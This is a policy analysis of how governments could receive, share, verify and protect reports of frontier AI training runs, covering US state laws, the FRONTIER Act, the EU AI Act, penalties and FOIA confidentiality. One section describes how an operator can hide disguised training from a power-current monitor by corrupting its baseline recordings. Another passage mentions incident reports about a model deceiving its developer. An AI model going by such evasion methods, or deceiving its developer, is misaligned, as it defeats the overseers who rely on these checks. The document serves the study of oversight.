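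The company also sends its quarterly internal-use summary to three states. By September the summary might mention the new model, but the laws do not require it to name a model or give its training compute, and a company that has made no assessment has nothing to summarise. The public documents involve less duplication because California and New York require identical frameworks and transparency reports, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* points out. One web page can therefore satisfy both states.

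No one therefore has to tell an American agency about this run before the company publishes its transparency report on 1 October. By then the Commission will have known about the run, which took place in Ohio, for 150 days. If the company had not planned to sell the model in Europe, no one would have had to tell the Commission either.

New York has the best chance of closing this gap without a new statute. Its disclosure statement must contain all the information the office requires, and the office may consider further reporting requirements by rule. The office could try to add a line for planned runs. A company would probably object that the statute's list concerns who the developer is, and the law covers only models with some connection to New York. The Illinois act uses the same words about its disclosure statement but has no matching clause on further requirements. In California, the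 Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year and consider whether companies can tell before training that the law will cover them. Definitions that let them tell would make a later duty to report runs easier to write, but the department cannot create that duty.

### Central filing or several recipients

The first argument for central filing is that it would spare the company from sending out four copies of its report on the August incident. The copies take little effort to write, but the company's lawyers have to check each one against a different statute while its engineers are still working out what happened. The number of parallel duties may also grow, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

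Theft is a more serious concern. If fifteen companies sent their quarterly training-run reports to the four state recipients as well as a federal agency, governments would receive 300 files a year instead of 60, and a spy could target the office with the weakest security. There are also too few people with the relevant expertise for every state. The California office has hired at least one AI policy researcher, who helped write *Trust but Verify* (2026), by Singer, Bateman and colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment.

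Supporters of reporting to several recipients can point out that the federal reporting order did not survive a change of president, while California's law has stayed in force under a president who opposes it. A single agency might also ignore a warning because the politicians it answers to are friendly with the company, or use a report against a company they dislike. A state attorney general does not work for the President and could object to either. Singer and colleagues add that many governments will want incident reports when models cause serious harm within their borders. This strongly supports sending incident reports to the places affected, but it gives little reason to send every state the plans for a training run in Ohio.

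Some invented numbers help to compare these arguments. Suppose each body that holds a full report has a 2 per cent chance each year of having it stolen and a 20 per cent chance of missing a serious warning in it, and that the bodies fail independently.

| Bodies holding the report | Chance of at least one theft | Chance that all overlook the warning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 4% |
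| 5 | 9.6% | 0.03% |

Adding a second recipient provides most of the benefit of sharing a report, and each one after that mainly adds risk. In practice the benefit would be smaller, because officials who know that four other offices have the same report may each leave it to the others to act. The second body needs only the developer's name, the filing date, the start date and whether anyone has replied to notice that the first agency is doing nothing. One agency could therefore hold the full report while a body outside the President's control receives only these details.

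The states have already prepared for a partial move to central filing of incident reports. Each law allows the state to designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document with equivalent or stricter incident-reporting standards, and developers can then meet the state's rules by meeting the federal ones. In California, this could leave the state office with no report of its own. New York requires developers to send the state office a copy of the federal report at the same time as they file it. Illinois will designate a federal standard only if that standard also requires independent audits.

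Since guidance documents qualify, the reporting system that Emil Michael is building for the President's task force could in principle serve this purpose in California and New York, if its stated standards are at least as strict as theirs. A true single entry point would send one form to every body entitled to it, but the governments would first have to agree on the form. IAPS recommended in 2024 that BIS bring together companies, researchers and other interested groups to develop reporting standards, and the states could join such a process.

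### Federal preemption

Congress could instead end the parallel duties by preemption, passing a federal law that displaces state laws on the same subject. In 2025 the Senate rejected a moratorium on state AI laws. That December, President Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state laws that were more than "minimally burdensome". *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) reports that the order also directed the Commerce Department to explore withholding broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws.

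An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the task force would have to persuade a court that the statute conflicts with the Constitution or existing federal law. By late June 2026 the White House had given no sign of having sued a state or withheld money, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump tried to block states from regulating AI* (2026). Brennen counted 109 new AI laws in 29 states by 1 July, down from 121 in 39 states at the same point in 2025. He found no simple link between a state's broadband funding and whether it had passed an AI law.

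The federal bills are a greater threat to the state channels. OpenAI published its own proposal for a federal framework on 2 June, around the time that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan put forward a draft called the Great American AI Act (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). The FRONTIER Act, which followed in July, would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, independent audits or incident reporting, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* from the Office of Rep. Trahan. The summary names the existing California, New York and Illinois statutes as the clause's targets, even though the clause refers to "new" obligations.

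In exchange, state attorneys general could opt in to receive reports and could sue for penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. This would preserve some protection against political capture, because a state could act when the federal government did not. But it would move the state role from emergency managers and New York's specialist office to lawyers, whose main tool is a lawsuit. It would also increase the number of offices holding each report, to 51 if all fifty states opted in. The bill could limit this by sending attorneys general a receipt and letting them see the full report only when they open an investigation.

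The opt-in could not give the states any training-run reports, because the FRONTIER Act does not require companies to make them. If a state tried to require them itself, a notice of a planned run would probably count as transparency about catastrophic risk, which the bill reserves to the federal government. The bill could therefore leave both the federal government and the states without training-run reports.

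ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* proposes a test that would avoid this result. Congress should preempt state law only where it has created a strong federal framework, and only for the specific function it has chosen to take over. Congress could then take over incident reporting and leave states free to require notice of training runs until there is a federal requirement. Companies might have to notify several states for a while, which would give them a reason to support a federal requirement.

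### Rules for passing reports on

Even with a single recipient, other agencies will sometimes need the information, since few offices can both assess a model's knowledge of biology and secure a data centre. State laws set loose rules for this sharing. In California, the Office of Emergency Services or the Attorney General may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies, but must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security. Illinois has nearly the same rule. New York's office may send both incident reports and internal-use summaries to any other governmental entity, and may consider those risks but does not have to.

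None of these laws limits what the receiving body may do with a report or requires a log. They also differ on sharing with other states. New York can send a report to California, but the Illinois list of permitted recipients does not include other states, and California's probably doesn't either. If Illinois learned of an incident twelve days before California, as it could in the August example, its officials would have no clear authority to pass the report on to California.

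IAPS advised BIS to write clear criteria for when to share information with particular bodies. It also suggested tagging groups of reports on an issue so that a particular body could see them for a set period. Its most ambitious idea was for BIS to act as a clearing house that processes and triages reports before passing them on. Triage takes time and skilled staff, so it suits long answers about test results better than a short notice of a run that starts in eleven days. Tags would suit the short notice, because CISA's security advisers could see the relevant entries the day the company filed them.

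Applied to the specimen report, the rules might look like this:

| Who may ask | For what purpose | What they see | In what form |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Preparing tests | Compute, dates, training subjects, expected capabilities | Tagged access until testing ends |
| CISA | Offering security help | Contact, cluster, protections | Tagged access until the weights are secure |
| Intelligence agencies | Warning of theft or sabotage | Contact, site, dates | Tagged access during the run |
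| Energy Department laboratories | Assessing a nuclear or biological danger | The relevant test result | Viewing on the recipient's system, case by case |
| State attorneys general | Checking that the company filed and the agency replied | The receipt | Automatic copy |
| BIS export-control staff | An emergency that the agency's head confirms in writing | Only the entries that bear on it | Viewing on the recipient's system, case by case |

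For case-by-case access, a named official would state the purpose in writing and the recipient agency would answer within one working day. In an emergency, officials could share information by telephone and write down the reason within 24 hours. A body that received information could not pass it on without the recipient agency's consent. The rules must also apply within a department. Otherwise, if the recipient were the proposed Under Secretary of Commerce, staff could hand a red-team result to BIS as routine business.

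The log should record who saw which entries, when, for what purpose and when their access ends. An official who opened fifteen companies' files in one evening would be easy to spot. The recipient agency could send each company its part of the log every quarter, delaying any entry that would reveal an investigation. This would give companies some evidence that the agency was keeping its promises. An outside auditor could also check a sample of the stated purposes against what the receiving body did. The log would itself need protection, because a spy could learn from it which developers the intelligence agencies were worried about.

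### Sharing with allied governments

Allied governments have good reasons to exchange some of this information. A company may train a model in one country, store copies of the weights in another and sell access worldwide. If OpenAI had reported the breach of the Australian health portal to the AI Office, for example, the government that most needed the details would have been outside the EU.

Warnings about attackers are the easiest information to share. A government that sees thieves using a particular flaw to enter data centres can describe the method without naming the affected company or mentioning its training run. Governments could also exchange yearly totals of large runs, which would help them decide whether their thresholds still make sense. But most countries have only a handful of companies that do such runs, so even a total can reveal who is training what.

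An ally needs details of a particular run when it can act on them. If Example AI's cluster were in Canada, the Canadian security services would need the site, the dates and a contact in order to protect it. They would not need the model's architecture or expected sales. Test results are harder to handle. If they revealed a serious flaw in widely used software, an ally could repair its own systems, but its intelligence agencies could also exploit the flaw before anyone repaired it.

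Governments face several obstacles to sharing training-run reports with each other. The American state laws were plainly written for domestic use. California and Illinois do not list foreign governments among the bodies that may receive reports, and New York's term "governmental entities" is too vague for an official to rely on. In the EU, Article 78 of the AI Act allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with foreign regulators that have a suitable confidentiality arrangement with it. CAISI tests models but is not a regulator, so it might not qualify even with such an arrangement. No two governments appear to have a public agreement on sharing training-run reports.

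Mistrust may be harder to overcome than the law. American companies would fear that the Commission might use a report from Washington as evidence for a fine, or that a foreign ministry might pass their plans to a local competitor. European officials have reason to be cautious too, because the American order of June 2026 against Anthropic's models applied to every foreign national, including citizens of allied countries. An agreement could ease some of the companies' fears by limiting the use of shared reports to security and testing, and by forbidding the receiving government to pass them on without the sender's consent. Intelligence services already commonly require such consent when they share information with each other.

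Governments could begin by sharing information with the company's permission. Example AI could tick a box on its April notice to let the recipient agency tell the Commission that the company had filed, and share the planned compute and dates. This would reveal little, because Example AI has to notify the Commission of the model by 4 May anyway. Officials on both sides could then compare the figures.

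## How an agency can check that reports are true and complete

Reporting can fail in three ways. A company may never report a training run, and officials can find that run only if they have information about companies that have sent them nothing. A company may file a false report, for example by claiming RAND security level 3 for a cluster that has only reached level 2. Officials can find a false entry by comparing it with another record of the same fact. Or a company may file a report that is true but uninformative, calling its protections "industry-standard" and its test results "satisfactory". Officials can identify such a report by asking somebody who knows what the company left out.

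| Check | Unreported run | False report | Uninformative report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster owners' reports | Show who could have carried one out | Can expose a wrong site or chip count | No help |
| Cloud providers' customer records | Can reveal one on rented chips | Can expose wrong dates or compute | No help |
| Power and chip-purchase data | Can reveal an unexplained cluster | Can expose large errors in compute | No help |
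| Independent auditors | Can find one in the company's own records | Can test most entries | Can see what the company left out |
| Staff reports | Can reveal one anywhere | Can expose any entry | Can supply what is missing |
| Inspection | Only at sites the agency knows about | Can test entries on hardware and protections | Can fill some gaps |

### What other companies' records show

A run on 100,000 chips involves a chip seller, an electricity supplier and often a cloud provider, all of which keep records for their own purposes. The cluster trigger in BIS's 2024 proposal covered owners as well as developers, according to Orrick's *Proposed AI Reporting Requirements Tracking the Development of Foundational AI Models* (2024). If Example AI rented its cluster in Ohio, the owner's report would give the agency the site and the number of chips. It would show that a run was possible, but not that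 one took place. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked BIS to clarify whether a company had to keep reporting the same cluster. Companies should keep reporting so that the agency can cross-check, because an owner can double the size of a cluster or sell it within a year.

A cloud provider knows more, because it bills customers for the chips they use. *Governing Through the Cloud* points out that a customer's total compute is an upper limit on the compute used in any single run, even if the provider doesn't know what the customer is doing. At full speed, the chips in the example need about 1.16 million chip-days to perform 10^26 operations, so a provider could disregard any customer that used fewer chip-days than that. The example run takes nine million chip-days. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a proposal for providers to add up each customer's chip-hours and set warnings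 at fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at data or code.

A customer can defeat this by spreading the run over ten providers and carrying the saved weights from one to the next, so that each provider sees only 900,000 chip-days. The agency could still find the run by combining the providers' records, as *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) suggests, but only if the providers had established who really owned each account. A developer that owns its cluster, as Example AI does, has no cloud provider whose records the agency could check.

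The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, proposed a chip registry that would cover such developers. Chaudhry (2024), in *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements*, asked BIS to register every large cluster in the United States, down to the individual chips. Chipmakers would report large purchases and the buyers' identities, and buyers would report resales. Chaudhry also suggested that a cluster threshold of 10^19 operations per second might be more appropriate. That threshold would cover Example AI's cluster.

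Within a year, sellers would have to confirm where chips were by timing how long the chips took to reply to a signal. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that replies within a thousandth of a second is at most 150 kilometres from the sender. The registry would show that Example AI owned 100,000 chips and had filed nothing, but it would not show what the chips were doing.

Little of this has become law for clusters inside the United States. BIS's November 2026 rule concerns exports. BIS expects suppliers to keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Advanced chips for American companies' sites in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need no licence if monthly reports give the parties, destination, quantity and computing power. If a data centre refuses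 to provide customer information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

*BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports that the BIS rule requires a licence once a company from China or another restricted country gets access to computing power equal to about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. An owner of 100,000 chips in Ohio has no comparable duty to tell BIS about them. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Nvidia has announced it will require some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are, but this is a company policy and, like the BIS rule, applies abroad.

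### How closely an outsider can estimate a run

An agency can apply the European Commission's hardware formula from outside, but it usually has to guess the utilisation. The table uses an assumed range of 25 to 50 per cent where the agency has no better information. Its estimate from electricity is based on an assumed steady site draw of 140 megawatts for 80 to 90 days and an assumed 1.2 to 1.6 kilowatts per chip, including the chip's share of the servers, network and cooling. These figures imply 87,500 to 117,000 chips.

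| What the agency knows | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 chips for 90 days, utilisation unknown | None | 7.8 × 10^26 | No limit |
| Electricity use, with assumed utilisation | 1.5 × 10^26 | 4.5 × 10^26 | 3.0 |
| 100,000 chips for 90 days, with assumed utilisation | 1.9 × 10^26 | 3.9 × 10^26 | 2.0 |
| The same, with logs showing 38 to 42 per cent utilisation | 3.0 × 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^26 | 1.1 |

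The true figure is 3.1 × 10^26. Even the range estimated from electricity is entirely above 10^26, so if the site carried out a single run, the company had to report it. But officials could not use that estimate to detect a company that falsely reported 2 × 10^26. At a site a third as large, the range would be 0.5 to 1.5 × 10^26, and officials could not tell whether the law applied. Many chips are also about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, so an agency that doesn't know which the company used has to double the upper figures.

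The larger uncertainty is whether there was a single run. Four runs of 7.8 × 10^25 operations would use the same chips and electricity as one run four times the size, but none would be reportable. The company might also have spent the three months serving a finished model to customers. An outside estimate therefore gives officials good reason to ask questions, but it doesn't prove that a company broke the law.

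### Telling training from other work

Researchers are trying to check what operators declare by measuring the chips. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor around the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current. He fitted a statistical model only to the declared activity, which was serving a language model or sitting idle, and had it flag anything that looked different. It flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. When the operator alternated training with declared work, it detected all 188 training episodes, typically within three seconds.

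This is a strong result for one chip and a small language model, but the method would be hard to apply to the cluster in Ohio. The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, monitors on 100,000 chips would raise about 11,000 an hour, so an agency would have to sample chips or combine their signals.

An operator can also corrupt the recordings of permitted work. Adding 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm threshold completely hid one kind of disguised run. The monitor still flagged undisguised training, so an inspector who tested it only with undisguised training would have thought it was working. Inspectors would have to supervise the recording themselves. Even then, the method could show that Example AI was training when it claimed to be serving customers, but not how many operations the run used.

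Repeating the training would be a more direct check, but it takes too much computing. *SciCheck* (2026) tests whether a model came from the training its developer describes. For models with 300,000 weights, the check took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long as retraining the model, because it includes a full run for comparison. At 1.7 times, checking the example run would occupy the same cluster for 153 days. Replaying short samples takes much less computing, but *OVIG* (2026) notes that different chips and software can give slightly different results from the same calculation. It also finds that mathematical proofs of correct computation still take too much computing for routine use on large models.

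### Auditors and inspectors

An independent auditor can avoid most of these problems by reading the company's own logs. The FRONTIER Act would require large frontier developers to hire one every year. The bill's U.S. House of Representatives text would give the auditor access to all the records, staff and systems it needs and forbid the company to make payment depend on the result. But the company would choose the auditor, and the audit would test whether the company followed its own published safety framework, so a company could pass without having told anyone about a run.

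Congress could extend the audit by having the auditor list every computing job above 100,000 chip-days and match each one to a report. For the example run, the logs would reduce the uncertainty about compute to around 10 per cent, and the auditor could check whether there were only two copies of the weights. The audit would miss work on computers the company had not disclosed. It might also come most of a year after the run, too late to help protect the weights during training.

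Auditors are especially useful against uninformative reports, because they can compare a summary with the results behind it. Chaudhry gives the example of a company testing whether its model would help 100 biologists obtain a biological weapon. The company could truthfully report an average improvement of 10 per cent even if ten of them improved by 20 per cent. He wanted BIS to receive the raw data, or at least the range and distribution of results. The range and distribution would be enough for a routine report, and an auditor could check them against the raw data without taking a copy.

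Officials who visit the cluster can count chips, read the electricity meter and check whether the test machines have an internet connection, but they cannot see what the chips computed before they arrived. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a tamper-evident fingerprint of all the data that enters and leaves a data centre. If officials later had doubts, the company would have to show that the jobs it had declared accounted for the traffic. The method does not look for hidden clusters. Infrared images can reveal the heat of an undeclared data centre, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, but heat alone does not show who is using the centre or for what.

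### Staff and third parties

An employee may know about a run that appears in no outside record, or that the security team disagreed with the level the company reported. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that whistleblowers need no new or complex technology, so an agency can use this source immediately.

In 2024, several groups therefore urged BIS to open a channel for employees. FLI proposed a confidential channel that would let staff remain anonymous. Chaudhry argued that employees are likely to discover dangerous capabilities first and may fear reprisals for raising them internally. Some may disagree with how their employer has presented a result. Palisade Research wanted employees to be able to tell BIS how a company's reports might be inaccurate or misleading. IAPS recommended a voluntary channel for both staff and third parties. Outsiders can be well informed.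 The government's June 2026 order against Anthropic, for example, followed a report by researchers at Amazon.

BIS never finished its rule, so none of these channels opened under it. California's SB-53 protects some employees who report to the state Attorney General or a federal authority, and requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel. But the law covers only staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, which leaves out the engineers who run a cluster. Covered staff must also have reason to believe that the company is creating a catastrophic danger or violating SB-53, and failing to report a training run doesn't violate it.

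The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) covers "AI violations" and security lapses that could let someone steal AI technology. According to Congress Docket, the Senate version would forbid employers to retaliate against employees or contractors who reported either, and would let those workers complain to the Secretary of Labor. That would protect an employee who revealed that a cluster's security was really at RAND level 2.

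The FRONTIER Act is weaker on this point. It would let members of the public report incidents in confidence, but an unreported run does not count as an incident. The Under Secretary also would not have to review any reports except the companies'. The bill has no clause against retaliation, although the June discussion draft it came from included whistleblower protections, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

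Staff reports have limits too. An employee may be mistaken or hold a grudge, and a small team working on a secret run may stay loyal and report nothing. The agency should treat a tip as a reason to check the chip and power records, which can support or contradict it without exposing the informant.

### What a penalty should punish

Suppose Example AI has $10 billion in yearly revenue and reports nothing throughout the 90-day run. The table shows the maximum fine if each law's penalty applied to that failure to report, although the penalties in California's SB-53 and the FRONTIER Act are for breaching other duties.

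| Law | Maximum penalty | Fine for 90 days of silence |
|---|---|---|
| DPA | $10,000 or a year in prison, for wilful refusal | $10,000 |
| EU AI Act | 3 per cent of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $300 million |
| SB-53 | $1 million per violation | $1 million |
| FRONTIER Act, reporting duties | $1 million per violation per day | $90 million |
| FRONTIER Act, registration | $10,000 per day | $900,000 |

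If a chip costs $2 an hour to rent, the cluster costs $4.8 million a day. California's maximum penalty would equal the cost of five hours of computing. A company that expected its notice to cause even a day's delay would save money by breaking the law. A bill in the U.S. Senate would instead set a minimum fine of $1 million a day for developers that withhold required information.

Heavy penalties for wrong answers can make reports defensive. If an error can cost $90 million, lawyers will replace "level 3 expected by 1 July" with a sentence that commits the company to nothing. A fine for not filing gives the company no reason to be vague, because it can avoid the fine by filing.

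Companies may report even when penalties are weak. Major developers answered BIS's 2024 survey although the fine for refusing was trivial, perhaps because they wanted good relations with the government or because their managers took the prison term seriously. One survey is little evidence that companies would keep answering every quarter, particularly after an order like the one against Anthropic. Even large fines don't guarantee reports if companies can dispute what the law covers, as they can with incidents under the EU AI Act.

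The chance of discovery matters as much as the size of the fine. If officials find one hidden run in ten, a $300 million fine costs a company an average of $30 million for each hidden run. If better records and reports from employees let officials find half, the average rises to $150 million.

The FRONTIER Act forbids developers from making statements they know to be false, but excuses false statements made reasonably and in good faith. The rule covers only the public reports that accompany a model's release, but a law on training-run reports could adopt it and give companies 14 days to correct a figure that had changed. If Example AI reported 3.1 × 10^26 operations and later extended the run to 4.5 × 10^26, it would owe no fine as long as it sent the new figure in time. If it had hidden the run, the fine would grow every day until it filed a report. If a company gave a vague answer, the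 agency should ask a more specific question and start the daily fine only if the company refused to answer.

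## Confidentiality and personal privacy: who else may see or use a report

In its report of 20 April, Example AI gives the site of its cluster and the date when the weights will be complete, and admits that its security is at RAND level 2. The company is more likely to report its security level honestly if it knows who else may read the report and what they may do with it. A promise to keep the report "confidential" is too vague, because the word covers four different protections and a law can provide one without the others.

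| Protection | What could happen without it | Main US law |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy from the public | A journalist, or a spy posing as one, requests every notice filed this year | DPA section 705(d); FOIA exemptions 3 and 4 |
| Secrecy from competitors | An official or contractor tells a rival the planned compute and dates | DPA section 705(d); Trade Secrets Act |
| Limits on the government's own use | Export officials use a test result to restrict the model | Almost none |
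| Privacy of individuals | A manager works out which engineer contacted the agency | Privacy Act; FOIA exemptions 6 and 7 |

### Secrecy under the Defense Production Act

BIS relied on section 705 of the DPA to compel reports. Section 705(d), printed in the U.S. Code's *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*, protects information obtained under the section if the President deems it confidential or the company supplying it asks for confidential treatment. Nobody may publish or disclose it unless the President determines that withholding it is contrary to the interest of the national defence. A wilful breach carries the same maximum penalties as a refusal to report, a $10,000 fine and a year in prison.

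A regulation, 15 CFR 702.3, applies the ban to BIS's industrial surveys. BIS deems every survey answer confidential, and a company may also request confidential treatment. BIS said in the Federal Register (2015) that such a request would probably be redundant. It might matter for training-run reports, though, because a quarterly notice that a company sends unprompted isn't obviously a survey answer. BIS promised in its 2024 proposal to treat everything submitted under the rule as confidential, but a careful company would still add a one-line request to each notice, which would bring the notice under the statute directly.

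The Under Secretary for Industry and Security, who heads BIS, now holds the President's power to lift the ban. Suppose a report shows that a model can find flaws in the software that runs power stations. The Under Secretary could decide that keeping this secret harms the national defence, which under the DPA includes protecting critical infrastructure, and publish the finding. That might be the right decision, but neither section 705(d) nor 702.3 requires BIS to warn the company first.

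"Confidential" in this law doesn't mean "classified", as BIS explained in 2015. So an official can read a report without a security clearance, and the government's rules for storing classified documents don't automatically apply.

It is less clear whether the ban covers disclosure to other federal agencies. In 1953 Congress added a paragraph on information collected by the Office of Price Stabilization, a Korean War price-control agency. The paragraph barred disclosure to other agencies as well as to the public, with exceptions for Congress and the Justice Department. Congress deleted it in 1992, and the remaining ban doesn't mention other agencies. A court would probably conclude that the ban permits sharing within the government, since Congress named other agencies when it wanted to exclude them. BIS also carries out many of its studies at other agencies' request.

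If Congress stops renewing section 705, the secrecy clause will end along with the power to collect information. The U.S. Code preserves prosecutions for offences committed before the section expires, so the government could still prosecute an earlier leak. It also preserves lawsuits over earlier "rights", and a company would argue that confidentiality is one of them. It would be safer for a reporting law to state that the secrecy continues after expiry.

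BIS still conducts industrial surveys. On 16 November 2026 the Pentagon announced a survey of about 500 manufacturing entities, according to Newsroom America. But in July 2026 the survey rules in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, still did not include the proposed section on AI, 702.7. The DPA's protections would cover new training-run reports only if BIS revived the rule or sent another survey.

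### What happens when someone requests a report

FOIA lets almost anyone ask a federal agency for its records. Suppose BIS has finalised its rule, and on 1 June 2027 a journalist asks for every training-run notice filed that year. BIS would have 20 working days to respond, until 30 June, and could take ten more in unusual circumstances, such as needing to consult another agency.

BIS has to be careful even when it refuses a request. If it replies that it has one notice from Example AI but cannot release it, the journalist learns that the company is probably training a model above 10^26 operations. An agency may refuse to confirm or deny that a record exists when the answer would itself reveal exempt information.

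BIS would probably begin with exemption 3, which covers information that another statute protects. That statute must leave the agency no discretion, set particular criteria for withholding, or refer to particular types of matter. The journalist could argue that section 705(d) does none of these, because it lets the President release information and can cover whatever a company wants to hide. BIS would answer that the national defence test is a particular criterion, and it would probably win, but a new law could avoid the argument by naming the protected subjects. The U.S. Code's *Safeguards information* does this for detailed security measures at nuclear sites and refers directly to exemption 3. A reporting law could use similar wording for the entries on protections and on who holds the weights.

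If exemption 3 does not apply, BIS may still be able to withhold information under exemption 4, which covers trade secrets and privileged or confidential commercial or financial information that BIS obtained from a person. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that information is confidential at least where its owner customarily keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The planned dates of Example AI's run would meet this test, but the number of chips might not if the chief executive had already disclosed it to investors. BIS would then need exemption 3 to withhold that number, because FOIA requires an agency to release any part of a record that it can reasonably separate from the exempt parts.

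FOIA exemptions generally allow an agency to withhold a record but do not require it to. The Trade Secrets Act removes that choice for most exemption 4 material by making it a crime for a federal employee to disclose such information without legal authority. A convicted employee can be imprisoned for up to a year and must lose the job. But the Act covers only federal officers and employees and a few other groups, which may not include an outside contractor who analyses reports for an agency. Section 705(d) applies to "any person" who wilfully violates its ban on disclosure, so it provides better protection against a contractor who later works for a competitor.

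If BIS thought it might have to release part of the notice, a 1987 executive order would generally require it to tell Example AI first and consider the company's objections. Example AI could then ask a court to block the release. If BIS refused the request, the journalist could appeal within the Commerce Department and then sue. A federal judge would consider the question afresh, and BIS would have to justify each refusal.

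### Voluntary reports and other recipients

These protections depend on how the government obtained the report, so changing the recipient can unintentionally remove some of them.

| How the recipient gets the report | DPA secrecy | Exemption 3 | Exemption 4 | Trade Secrets Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIS compels it under the DPA | Yes | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| Another federal agency compels it under the DPA | Yes, if the company asks or the agency deems it confidential | Probably | Yes | Yes |
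| BIS passes a DPA report to CAISI | Probably | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| The company gives it to CAISI voluntarily | No | Only under certain research agreements | Yes | Yes |
| Congress adds the duty to the FRONTIER Act | No | Only if Congress extends the bill's exemption | Yes | Yes |
| A state office compels it | No | No | No | No |

The "yes" entries under exemption 4 and the Trade Secrets Act assume that the information is commercial and that the company has kept it private. FOIA does not cover state offices, which apply their own public-records laws.

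A voluntary report to CAISI would not have the DPA's criminal penalty or its protection against disclosure by contractors. It would not automatically become public, because exemption 4 and the Trade Secrets Act apply to voluntary reports too. If CAISI and the company had signed a cooperative research and development agreement, a standard type of federal contract, another statute would forbid disclosure of the company's trade secrets. CAISI's agreements would need a clause on contractors to replace the rest of the DPA's protection.

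If BIS sent CAISI a copy of a compelled report, the DPA's confidentiality rule would probably cover the copy, because that rule protects information obtained under section 705 wherever it is kept. The same facts would not have this protection if the company emailed them to CAISI separately. If the administration split the report into a compulsory notice to BIS and voluntary answers to CAISI, the voluntary answers would therefore have weaker legal protection, even though they would be more sensitive.

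The Pentagon is better placed than most alternatives because Title 10 of the U.S. Code, which covers the armed forces, contains a separate power to collect information with an almost identical secrecy clause. That clause could protect reports collected under that power, but the Pentagon would still have a conflict of interest as a major customer.

### SB 53, the FRONTIER Act and Article 78

California's SB 53 exempts three kinds of documents from the state's Public Records Act: incident reports, assessments of risk from internal use, and reports from covered employees. The Office of Emergency Services must limit access to the internal-use assessments to staff with a specific need to know, but the law has no matching rule for incident reports. In its findings, the Legislature justified the exemptions on the grounds that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to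 an incident. Neither reason fits a routine notice of a training run well. None of the three exemptions covers such a notice, so a state that added a duty to report runs would have to add an exemption too.

The FRONTIER Act leaves a similar gap. The bill's text from the U.S. House of Representatives exempts from FOIA the assessments by independent verification organisations and the related summaries and supporting material. It doesn't exempt incident reports, quarterly risk summaries or the unredacted copies of public documents that companies must send to the Under Secretary. It provides for a confidential channel and need-to-know access for incident reports and risk summaries, but those are instructions to the agency and wouldn't necessarily justify refusing a FOIA request. A company would have to rely on exemption 4, which may not cover an account of how a model deceived its developer,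 because a court could question whether this is commercial information.

Even the exemption for assessments has a small drafting flaw. A statute enacted since October 2009 must specifically cite exemption 3 to qualify under it, and the bill cites only FOIA as a whole. A court would probably still apply such plain words from a later Congress, but adding "(b)(3)" would avoid the dispute.

Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and everyone else involved in applying the Act to respect the confidentiality of what they learn. The protected interests include trade secrets, source code, inspections and national security. The treaty that governs the EU's institutions also binds EU officials to professional secrecy, even after they leave office. Under the Act, authorities may request only data that is strictly necessary for their work, and must delete it once they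 no longer need it. American agencies have less freedom to delete data, because the Federal Records Act lets them destroy records only under schedules that the National Archives has approved.

Some documents covered by Article 78 of the AI Act may still become public. EU residents can request documents from the Commission under Regulation 1049/2001. The Commission must refuse if disclosure would undermine public security. If disclosure would harm only a company's commercial interests, the Commission must still release the document when there is an overriding public interest, a test that FOIA exemption 4 does not include. The AI Act also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, subject to the protection of trade secrets, so a notified model's existence may become public.

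| | DPA section 705(d) | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act | Article 78 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protects a training-run report? | Yes, if compelled under the DPA | No | Not expressly | Yes, for the EU notice |
| Stated exemption for incident reports | No | Yes | No | General duty of confidentiality |
| Limits use against the company? | No | No | No | Only limits what authorities may request |
| Regular public or legislative summary | None required | Yearly, from 2027 | Yearly, from 2028 | List of models, under Article 52 |

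### Using a report against the company that filed it

Section 705(d) forbids publishing or disclosing information but doesn't limit the government's own use of it, so it doesn't stop an agency from acting on what it reads. Until 1970, section 705 gave individuals immunity from prosecution over self-incriminating testimony that it compelled. Congress repealed that provision, and officials now decide case by case whether to grant immunity under a general statute. Companies have no constitutional privilege against self-incrimination.

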